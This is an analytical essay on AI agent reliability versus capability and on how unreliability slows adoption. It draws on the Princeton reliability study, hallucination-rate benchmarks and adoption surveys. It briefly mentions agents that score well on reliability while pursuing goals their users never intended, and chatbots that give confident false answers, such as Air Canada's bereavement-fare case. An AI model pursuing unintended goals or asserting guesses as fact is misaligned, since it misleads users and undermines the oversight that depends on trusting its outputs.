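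The specialised models' successes in materials science, neuroscience and law all come from tests run by the teams that built them. All three models were adapted from general Qwen models, so their results are better evidence for adapting a general model than for building a specialised one from scratch. The vision study provides the best evidence that specialised systems still have an advantage, because its authors had less at stake and the gaps it found are too large to be due to chance. It also provides the best evidence for general models, because in it GPT-6 Astra beat specialised systems at detecting and outlining objects.

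Of the four meanings of "outperform", these results best support doing better on average. A leading general model can attempt almost everything described here, while most of the specialised systems would score nothing outside their own fields. The vision results alone show that general models do not do better on every task. The meaning that matters most for displacement is doing better on a particular user's task, and that varies by user. For example, a scientist interpreting a spectrum has a good reason to switch to a general model, but a pathologist identifying cells does not.

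The claim about worst cases has barely been tested. Nearly all of these figures are average scores, which do not measure whether a model would give the same answer twice or how much damage its wrong answers would do.

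## Reliability and how it differs from capability

Suppose two AI agents each complete, on average, 60 out of 100 office tasks. The steady agent always completes the same 60 and fails the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of completing any task, so it might file an expense claim correctly today and lose an identical one tomorrow. Their average scores are the same, but a manager could leave the steady agent alone with the tasks it can do, and would have to check everything the erratic agent did.

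The two agents are equally capable but not equally reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to measure this kind of difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how engineers in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing decide whether to trust a machine, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an agent's core capability from how robustly it carries out a task.

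### Four dimensions of reliability

A consistent system behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Customers with identical claims would get different answers, and some might sue.

A robust system keeps working when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A booking agent is not robust if it understands "Friday morning" but books the wrong day when a customer writes "Friday AM", or if it abandons the booking because a website took too long to load.

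Predictability means that users can tell when the system is likely to fail. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The answer showed no sign of doubt, so the customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused the discount. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

Safety is about how much harm a system does when it fails. Two agents that organise files could each have a success rate of 80%, but one that sometimes deletes documents permanently is less safe than one that sometimes puts them in the wrong folder, which takes a few seconds to fix.

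This is a narrow meaning of safety. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent could do well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals its users never intended, which is what worries Carlsmith.

### Turning the dimensions into numbers

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and record the agent's success rate on it, p. The task then scores

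(2p − 1)²,

and outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. A success rate of 1 scores 1, a success rate of 0.8 scores 0.36 and a success rate of 0.5 scores 0. An agent that gets a task right four times out of five therefore earns little more than a third of the marks. The steady agent from the opening example scores 1, and the erratic one scores 0.04.

A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1 for consistency. This keeps consistency separate from capability, but it means a better model can score lower. If a better model raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 60%, consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the better model.

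A capability score can also easily mislead when an agent's results vary between runs. The erratic agent has a 99% chance of completing a given task at least once in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of completing it all five times. The 99% figure is relevant to a company that wants a working piece of code and can test each attempt, and the 8% figure to an airline that wants to treat five customers alike.

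The researchers also compare the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses from one run to the next. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if both answers are right.

The robustness score is the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate. If rewording the instructions cuts the success rate from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75.

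Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its right answers than its wrong ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Its users can expect about 30 of its next 100 answers to be wrong, but they cannot use its stated confidence to tell which ones.

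Rabanser and colleagues combine the two parts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. They subtract this from 1 so that a higher score is better. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. It would score 0.97 if it reported 95% on the answers it got right and 30% on the ones it got wrong.

The researchers calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which it breaks a rule by the average severity of the harm, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that did the worst kind of harm in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99. Because an agent could cause a disaster and still score this high, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions.

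### What the experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months up to May 2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact online or extracting figures from a spreadsheet. τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

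Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and changed the format of data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". They made tools fail at random. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model checked the records for broken rules, such as giving a customer too large a refund.

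Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose steadily. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The individual measures varied more:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models |
| Compliance with rules | Recent models broke far fewer |
| Coping with failed tools and changed formats | High for most models |
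| Coping with reworded instructions | Varied widely between models |
| Outcome consistency | Low or modest for all models |
| Discrimination | Improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse |

Even on τ-bench, where discrimination improved, most models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to do so. Models have therefore become better at estimating how often they fail, but not much better at recognising which answers are wrong.

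The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to solve a problem. The most common rule-breaking involved money, such as incorrect charges and refunds.

Princeton's *Agent*, a results page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shows how much one model's scores can vary between benchmarks and measures. GPT-5.5 completed 62.8% of tasks on one of two benchmarks and 79.5% on the other. Its robustness scores were close to perfect, at 0.95 and 0.97, but its consistency scores, which cover outcomes, actions and resources, were lower, at 0.61 and 0.84.

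The finding that reliability barely improved needs some qualification. Most models already scored close to 1 for coping with failed tools and changed formats, so those parts of the overall score had little room to rise. The test of failed tools was also fairly gentle, because only about 2% of calls failed for good. One call in five hit a fault, but the model could retry up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. The consistency formula also gives full marks to a model that fails a task every time, so some older models may have scored well on tasks they could never do.

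Other features of the experiment make the agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time will score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five attempts cannot split evenly. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the settings allowed, but many users leave it on.

The most important findings are the low outcome consistency and weak discrimination, which do not depend on how the researchers combined the scores. But these findings come from two benchmarks, one of them small, and the agents were set up in only one way for each. The final version of the paper, published at the ICML machine-learning conference, corrects how the preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

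### Errors in long tasks

The risk of failure grows with each step of a long task, as it does with each handover between systems. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance of completing n steps without an error is sⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
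| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets an agent do a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% turns an agent that usually fails at 100-step tasks into one that usually succeeds, even though the change looks tiny on a benchmark.

People often use this arithmetic to argue that agents cannot do long tasks. TinyFish's short essay *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured* accepts the arithmetic as roughly right but objects that the evidence does not supply a single success rate that applies to every step. Copying a number from one cell to another, for example, is much easier than deciding which supplier to trust.

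The assumption that errors are independent can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and fails 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its errors are concentrated in fewer tasks. If its error rate instead rises from 1% in the first 50 steps to 2% in the next 50, it completes only 22%. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had a similar problem in 2023. It became argumentative and made strange emotional claims in long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length.

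The assumption that agents never repair their mistakes is too pessimistic. People constantly make mistakes in long projects but still finish, because they notice and fix many of those mistakes. An agent that fails 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten failures in time has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

An agent can only correct an error it notices, so discrimination, the ability to tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones, matters a great deal for long tasks. An agent can easily tell that a web page has failed to load and try again. If it misreads an invoice for $1,900 as $9,100, no error message appears. It may copy the wrong amount into a spreadsheet, use it in a budget and send the payment, and each step makes the mistake harder to undo.

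Another way to deal with errors is to run several copies of an agent and take the majority answer. If three copies are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time when they all fail on the same questions. Rabanser and colleagues warn that AI agents often share training data and so tend to fail together, and that one agent's invented fact can become a premise for the agents that use its output.

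Voting therefore helps inconsistent agents more than consistent ones. If the erratic agent from the opening example answers questions and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five attempts will be right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single attempt. Voting would not help the steady agent, which fails the same 40 tasks every time, but its manager could assign those tasks to someone else. Voting is also unsuitable for actions that can't be safely repeated, such as sending a payment.

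### Whether high accuracy makes reliability redundant

A natural objection is that models will eventually become reliable just by becoming more capable. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report 100% confidence every time. If accuracy keeps rising, measuring reliability separately might be a waste of effort.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfectly accurate model but consider it irrelevant in practice. Current agents still fail many realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones. Until models are close to perfect, two with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision.

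A model that is right 99% of the time is a harder case, since many users might tolerate the remaining errors however they occur. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan respond in *New Paper*, an essay about the study, that high-stakes autonomous work needs accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stops being an issue. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach this. A company that makes a million payments a year would make 10,000 errors at 99% accuracy and ten at 99.999%.

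The objection is partly right about consistency. For a given average success rate, the consistency formula gives its lowest score when every task has the same success rate. An agent that averages 90% therefore scores at least 0.64 for outcome consistency, and one that averages 99% scores at least 0.96. Good calibration also becomes easy at a 99% success rate, because an agent that always reports 99% confidence will be about right.

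However, high accuracy guarantees much less about the other measures. If a model is 99% accurate, the 1% of answers it gets wrong could look exactly like the right ones. Those errors could be trivial slips or deleted databases, and the accuracy score would be the same. The model might also be much less accurate when real customers word their requests differently from the benchmark. So rising accuracy should eventually make results consistent, but it won't necessarily limit the damage from the errors that remain.

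The threshold of 99.9% or more is also an absolute standard, whereas the second step of the displacement argument requires general systems to be more reliable than people and specialised systems. People are not 99.999% accurate at most work. They typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, but Rabanser and colleagues did not give people the same task five times or compare people's confidence with their results. A claims handler might treat the same claim differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon. A general system could therefore be too unreliable to work unsupervised in a high-stakes job and still be more reliable than the person now doing it.

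### How fast reliability is improving

Reliability could lag behind accuracy and still improve quickly. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that extending their early trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability within a few years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before it, so moving from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as moving from 90% to 99%.

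This expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. An agent at 90% reliability needs four tenfold cuts in its failure rate to reach 99.999%. That would take eight years if each cut took two years, but only two years if each took six months. The study covers too short a period, and too few of the later cuts, to show which pace is more realistic.

More recent figures show that one kind of unreliability can change quickly. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that also tests robot control, asks models 3,000 factual questions and records how often they guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

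wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore leaves out the questions a model gets right. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15, its hallucination rate is 50%, although it gets only 15% of all the questions wrong.

In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

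The models that answer the most questions correctly are not the ones that guess least often. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The results below are approximate and use the net score to fill in missing figures.

| Model | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
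| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon but also gives about six times as many wrong answers. Fable would suit a quiz team, but a pharmacist with no time to check the answers might be better off with Argon, which usually declines to answer when it doesn't have the answer. The hallucination rate is misleading on its own, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a lower rate than Fable, yet it gives fewer correct answers and more wrong ones.

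Very small models can also be good at declining questions they can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny compared with the other models on the firm's list, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' claim that capability and reliability are separate properties.

The way developers test models may explain some of the guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more likely than not to be right. Developers who train and select models with such a penalty could reduce guessing without teaching the models any new facts.

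The change from one OpenAI model to the next suggests how much improvement is possible. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Such gains can also partly reverse, as they did when the figure rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures cover only one part of reliability. Each model took the test once, so the results do not show whether it would give the same answers again. The questions also test factual recall, and an agent that can look facts up may have less need to guess. Still, the gap between Google's models and the others suggests that general AI does not have to guess frequently.

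### Whether specialised systems are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested only general models, so their results do not show that specialised systems are more reliable. A general agent that scores 0.6 for consistency might be far less consistent than a specialised program, or more consistent.

There are still good reasons to expect some specialised systems to be more reliable at their own tasks. In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate it, engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what the system must do and under what conditions. They can specify all three for a railway signal. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet do so for a general agent, which might encounter any website, tool or instruction.

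A narrow range of outputs also makes reliability easier to measure. Artificial Analysis tests "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. Such a model might read a customer's complaint and decide whether to send it to the billing, technical or accounts team. The firm scores each answer as

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where p is the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and c is 1 if that option was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer with full confidence scores 100, and a wrong one scores 0. A wrong answer scores 37.5 if the model gave it a probability of only 50%. The firm also checks whether a decision changes when it rewords the question or moves the options around. This makes it easier to find out how reliable a decision model is, but does not show that it will be more reliable than a general one.

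Specialised systems can also be consistent without performing well. A simple program that rejects every refund request would score 1 for outcome consistency. Software that reads X-rays might give the same answer every time it sees the same X-ray and still make more mistakes when a hospital buys a new scanner.

Rabanser and colleagues note that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope", the range of conditions it can handle. Outside that range, it may be useless or harmful. A program built to find pneumonia in chest X-rays might still return a diagnosis if given a knee X-ray. Its reliability would then depend on whether the program or the hospital could detect that the image was outside its range.

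A company may be able to make a general model more consistent by narrowing its job, without replacing it with a specialised system. The models in the Princeton study generally behaved more consistently on τ-bench, where they had a limited set of tools and clear rules, than on GAIA, where they could search the open web. However, the tests also differ in other ways, and most of the models were badly overconfident on τ-bench.

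A direct comparison of the two kinds of system would require testing them on the same work under the same changes in conditions. A hospital could run its chest X-ray software and a general model five times on the same scans, then add scans from an unfamiliar machine and a few knee X-rays. It could also record each system's confidence in its answers and have radiologists grade the potential harm of each error. The general model might detect more cases of pneumonia but still be less reliable.

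## How unreliability affects adoption

Whether people will use a system depends on how much harm its errors do, as well as how often it makes them. A music app that recommends a bad song one time in 20 is merely annoying, but an agent that sends one payment in 20 to the wrong account could ruin its owner.

### Weighing errors against value

Suppose a system does a task correctly with probability p. A correct result is worth V, an error that nobody catches costs L, and running the system costs c either way. On average, each task is worth

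pV − (1 − p)L − c.

Suppose V is $100 for a task that a general system gets right 95% of the time at a cost of $0.50, and that a person gets right 98% of the time at a cost of $6. Using the system is then worth $94.50 − 0.05L per task, and using the person is worth $92 − 0.02L. The system is worth more if the failure cost, L, is below about $83, because its lower price makes up for its extra errors. At a failure cost of $1,000, using the person is worth $72 per task and using the system is worth $44.50.

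Now suppose the company can pay $3 for a check that corrects 80% of the system's errors before they do harm. The system still makes as many errors, but the success rate after checking rises from 95% to 99%. If a failure costs $1,000, the system is now worth $85.50, which is more than the person is worth.

The company could also check the person's work. If the check corrected the same share of the person's errors, the person would be worth $86.60 and would be the best option by a small margin. The table compares all four options in dollars per task.

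| Failure cost | System alone | Person alone | System with check | Person with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 94.00 | 91.80 | 95.40 | 90.56 |
| $100 | 89.50 | 90.00 | 94.50 | 90.20 |
| $1,000 | 44.50 | 72.00 | 85.50 | 86.60 |
| $10,000 | −405.50 | −108.00 | −4.50 | 50.60 |

The checked system is the best option when a failure costs less than about $817, and the checked person is best above that. At $10,000, every option except the checked person loses money. Unreliability therefore limits the system to tasks where errors cost little or are cheap to catch, and people keep the rest.

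The quality of the check matters as well as its price. If a failure costs $1,000, a system with a $3 check that corrects fewer than about 55% of its errors would be a worse choice than even an unchecked person. If the only way to check an answer is for a person to redo the task, the company pays for both the person and the system and saves nothing.

Checking costs less if the system can identify its doubtful answers. If it flagged a tenth of its tasks and those included all its errors, checking only the flagged tasks would cut the average checking cost from $3 to $0.30 per task. At a failure cost of $1,000, the system would then be worth $88.20, more than the person whose work is checked. Current agents are mostly poor at identifying their doubtful answers, as Rabanser and colleagues found, so their users often have to check everything.

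The same formula can compare a general system with a specialised one. If both cost the same to run, but the specialised system was right 97% of the time and the general one 95%, the specialised system would be worth $2.20 more per task when a failure costs $10 and $22 more when a failure costs $1,000. A company might give up $2.20 per task for the convenience of using one system for everything, but it would be less likely to give up $22. Unreliable general systems should therefore displace specialised ones first in tasks where errors cost little.

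The formula uses only averages, which is an important oversimplification. A firm that a single error could bankrupt will want more than a good average, and even Gwern concedes that fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. Such disasters are more likely because AI agents tend to fail together.

### Augmentation and automation in practice

Rabanser and colleagues argue that automation, in which nobody checks the output, demands more reliability than augmentation. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but it is too unreliable to work unsupervised.

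Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors. A programmer can read the suggested code before using it, so a bad suggestion usually wastes a few minutes. Programmers also have quick automatic checks. Code with certain kinds of mistake will not compile, meaning the computer cannot turn it into a working program, and test suites catch many of the other mistakes.

Usage has grown accordingly. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 analysis. Users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic sells Claude Code, but measures of use are harder to inflate than opinions about usefulness.

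Few other kinds of work have checks as good as these. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. One team's agent helped clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. Its developers learned of errors only when money was lost or an approval was delayed.

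The teams had got unreliable agents into use mainly by limiting what the agents could do:

- In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. In 47%, it took fewer than five.
- In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely.
- Some agents could read company systems but not change them. One such agent investigated software faults and wrote reports for engineers, who decided what to do.
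- Just over half of the systems served the organisation's own employees, who could spot mistakes before a customer saw them.

Among the systems whose developers described their methods, 74% had their outputs checked by people. Some teams used a second AI model to score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and spot-checked a random sample of the others. This is the cheaper kind of checking described above, but it works only as well as the second model recognises errors.

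These agents were still fast enough to be worth using when people checked their work. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some teams said their agents were still ten times faster than people. Gwern's argument that human supervisors hold agents back is therefore much stronger for share trading than for preparing insurance paperwork.

Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached users, and recruited many participants through their own professional networks. Their results are good evidence of how companies make unreliable agents usable, but cannot show how many agents were abandoned for being too unreliable.

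Human checks can also get worse with time. Someone who has approved 500 correct answers in a row may barely read the next one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of automation. They expect that people will either approve actions without properly checking them, or that systems requiring approval will lose out to less safe competitors. They recommend methods that need less attention, such as monitoring, limits on what a system can access, reversible actions and circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong.

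Developers are moving away from step-by-step approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several of its plans have used an automatic classifier by default since August 2026, though enterprise customers still have to opt in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's argument that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic benefits commercially if people accept it.

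Researchers define "automation" differently, so figures for it need care. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. That would include asking Claude to translate a letter and then reading the translation carefully, which is augmentation under the definition used here. Such figures measure how much work people delegate, but are weak evidence of how much they check.

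People delegate more when the product encourages it. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. Anthropic rated how much was left to the AI's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than the company's other products. Most of that gap came from users delegating more of the same kinds of work. A smaller gap remained when the underlying model was the same, so users can give a model more autonomy even if it hasn't become more reliable.

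### The pace of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, doubt that even much better AI would spread quickly. They distinguish between AI methods (such as a new language model), the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. A new method can appear overnight, but building a good product takes longer, and reorganising work around it takes longer still. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

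Their argument is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind modern chatbots.

One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent success came from detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Epic's tool was specialised, so this risk applies to complex models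 in general, and a hospital cannot assume that a system is reliable just because it is specialised.

AI systems also learn dangerous tasks more slowly. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each stage had to be safe enough to try on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think that agents for travel booking or customer service face a milder version of the same problem.

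Even where mistakes do little harm, organisations take time to change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still not visibly raised productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also required different training, hiring and management.

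One reply is that AI can do some of this work itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a capable AI could write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. There are early signs of this. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

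The reply is convincing about building products. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI models behind a social media feed can depend on about a million lines of ordinary code. Writing that code used to be a serious obstacle, but coding agents now do this sort of work. An agent that integrates software can also check its work easily, as programmers can.

But AI cannot speed up everything. If an insurer has to wait a year to learn which approved claims were fraudulent, a faster agent will not shorten the wait. Some of what an organisation knows is not written down, and the staff who know it may not want to explain it to an AI that would replace them. Regulators may also require a trial of fixed length.

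New companies could avoid some of these delays. A firm that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace, and it could take customers from firms that are slow to change. In software and other lightly regulated work, adoption could then be much faster than electrification was. In medicine or criminal justice, it is still reasonable to guess that adoption will take decades.

### What the adoption figures show

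Individuals have adopted general AI quickly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that generative AI reached about 53% adoption within three years of ChatGPT's release, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also cites a Microsoft estimate of 28.3% for US adoption in the second half of 2025, so the figure depends heavily on how one measures adoption.

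Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore how much people use a technology and what it costs to start using it. A personal computer was expensive, while a chatbot is often free. They cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

More recent estimates also suggest that many people use AI without depending on it. Stanford HAI cites research that put the number of US adults using generative AI at 115 million in 2026, up from 95 million a year earlier. The average user got an estimated $125 of value beyond what they paid, apparently per month, but the median was only $11.40. A minority of users therefore get most of the benefit, and half would lose little if their chatbot disappeared.

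Companies have been slower to adopt agents than chatbots. In 2025, in almost every business function, such as marketing or manufacturing, fewer than 10% of survey respondents were using agents at scale, and in most functions a majority used none. The technology industry was ahead, with 24% of its respondents using agents at scale in software engineering.

These figures come from McKinsey's 2025 survey. Tinkoff and colleagues report its 2026 successor, which makes it possible to see what changed.

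| Share of respondents reporting each | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use of AI in at least one function | 88% | 89% |
| Scaling AI across the organisation, among those using it | 38% | 44% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function, larger organisations | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function, smaller organisations | 22% | 22% |

Larger organisations here are those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The rise from 27% to 40% is substantial, but a multinational with agents in a single department would count towards the 40%. When the survey asked about each function separately, the share scaling agents was only about 12% in the highest function. By contrast, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots.

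McKinsey sells advice about AI, and its respondents described their own organisations, so the trends are probably more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Stanford HAI's figures for agents are not independent confirmation, because they come from the same series of surveys.

The survey also provides some rare evidence on whether general AI displaces specialised AI. Tinkoff and colleagues compared the 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains from AI with everyone else. In the first group, 77% were scaling chatbots, compared with 45% of the others, and 44% were scaling specialised AI tools, compared with 24%. The most successful users therefore seem to be adding both, whereas one might expect the heaviest chatbot users to have fewer specialised tools if general systems were already displacing them.

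Of the 20 teams whose agents Pan and colleagues studied, 14 used off-the-shelf models without fine-tuning, partly because they would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever the underlying model changed. Teams building agents therefore often chose general models over specialised ones, but some combined the two, for example in chemistry.

AI has also displaced workers more slowly than companies expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey predicted that AI would shrink their workforce over the following year, but in 2026, 14% reported that it had. Even so, the share predicting cuts in the coming year rose to 39%.

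### Other causes of slow adoption

Slow adoption is not in itself evidence of unreliability. One way to separate unreliability from other causes is to ask which obstacles would remain if every general system became perfectly reliable tomorrow.

Cost would remain an obstacle for some users. One in five respondents told McKinsey that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. But several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered running costs negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or senior engineers whose time their agents saved. So cost is a more serious obstacle to automating cheap work than expensive work. Unreliability also raises costs, because the company has to pay for checks.

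Access to data would also remain a problem, even if agents were perfectly reliable. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents handled confidential information, and some organisations could not send such data to an outside AI company. Others had old computer systems that were difficult to connect to an agent.

Rules and liability are harder to separate from unreliability. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 75% of 1,667 senior executives reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. IBM sells AI products and services, so this is tentative evidence. By contrast, when Pan and colleagues asked developers about their main priority, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance.

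The two surveys asked different questions of executives, who deal with lawyers and auditors, and developers, who deal with bugs. The developers' survey may also have missed projects that compliance staff had blocked. Still, both groups may be describing the same problem. Lawyers worry about an agent partly because it makes mistakes, and liability makes those mistakes more expensive for the company. Better reliability should eventually lead companies to ease their compliance rules, but this will take time where the committee responsible meets only twice a year.

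The way companies organise work may be the largest obstacle to adoption that has little to do with errors. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's profits, about the same as a year earlier. Almost three quarters of the most successful group had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the others. This resembles the history of electricity, though successful companies may just be better at reorganising in general.

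Unreliability still appears to be an important obstacle to adoption, especially for agents that act alone. The developers closest to the work ranked technical performance first, and the limits they placed on their agents seem meant mainly to protect against errors. But fixing reliability would remove only one of several obstacles, and companies would take time to deal with the others.

### Competition and early deployment

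Competition can have the opposite effect and push companies to deploy systems before they are reliable. Suppose an error costs $1,000, no cheap check exists and the company bears only $50 of the cost, while customers or bystanders bear the other $950. Under the formula, using the person is worth $72 and using the system is worth $44.50 when the full cost is counted. If the company counts only its own share, the person is worth $91 and the system $92, so it chooses the system.

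A race to be first has a similar effect. If early deployment brought in new customers worth an extra $30 per task, the unchecked system would be worth $74.50 even if the company paid for every error in full, and would again beat the person.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races are common, citing steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. Companies in these industries cut corners on safety because other people bore the consequences of accidents, and customers could rarely tell a safe product from a dangerous one. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear the consequences themselves, for instance through inspections and liability.

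Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars show how competition can reward safety. Waymo, which was cautious about deployment, has the best safety record of the companies they discuss and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes, and the lost licence makes this fairly convincing in Cruise's case.

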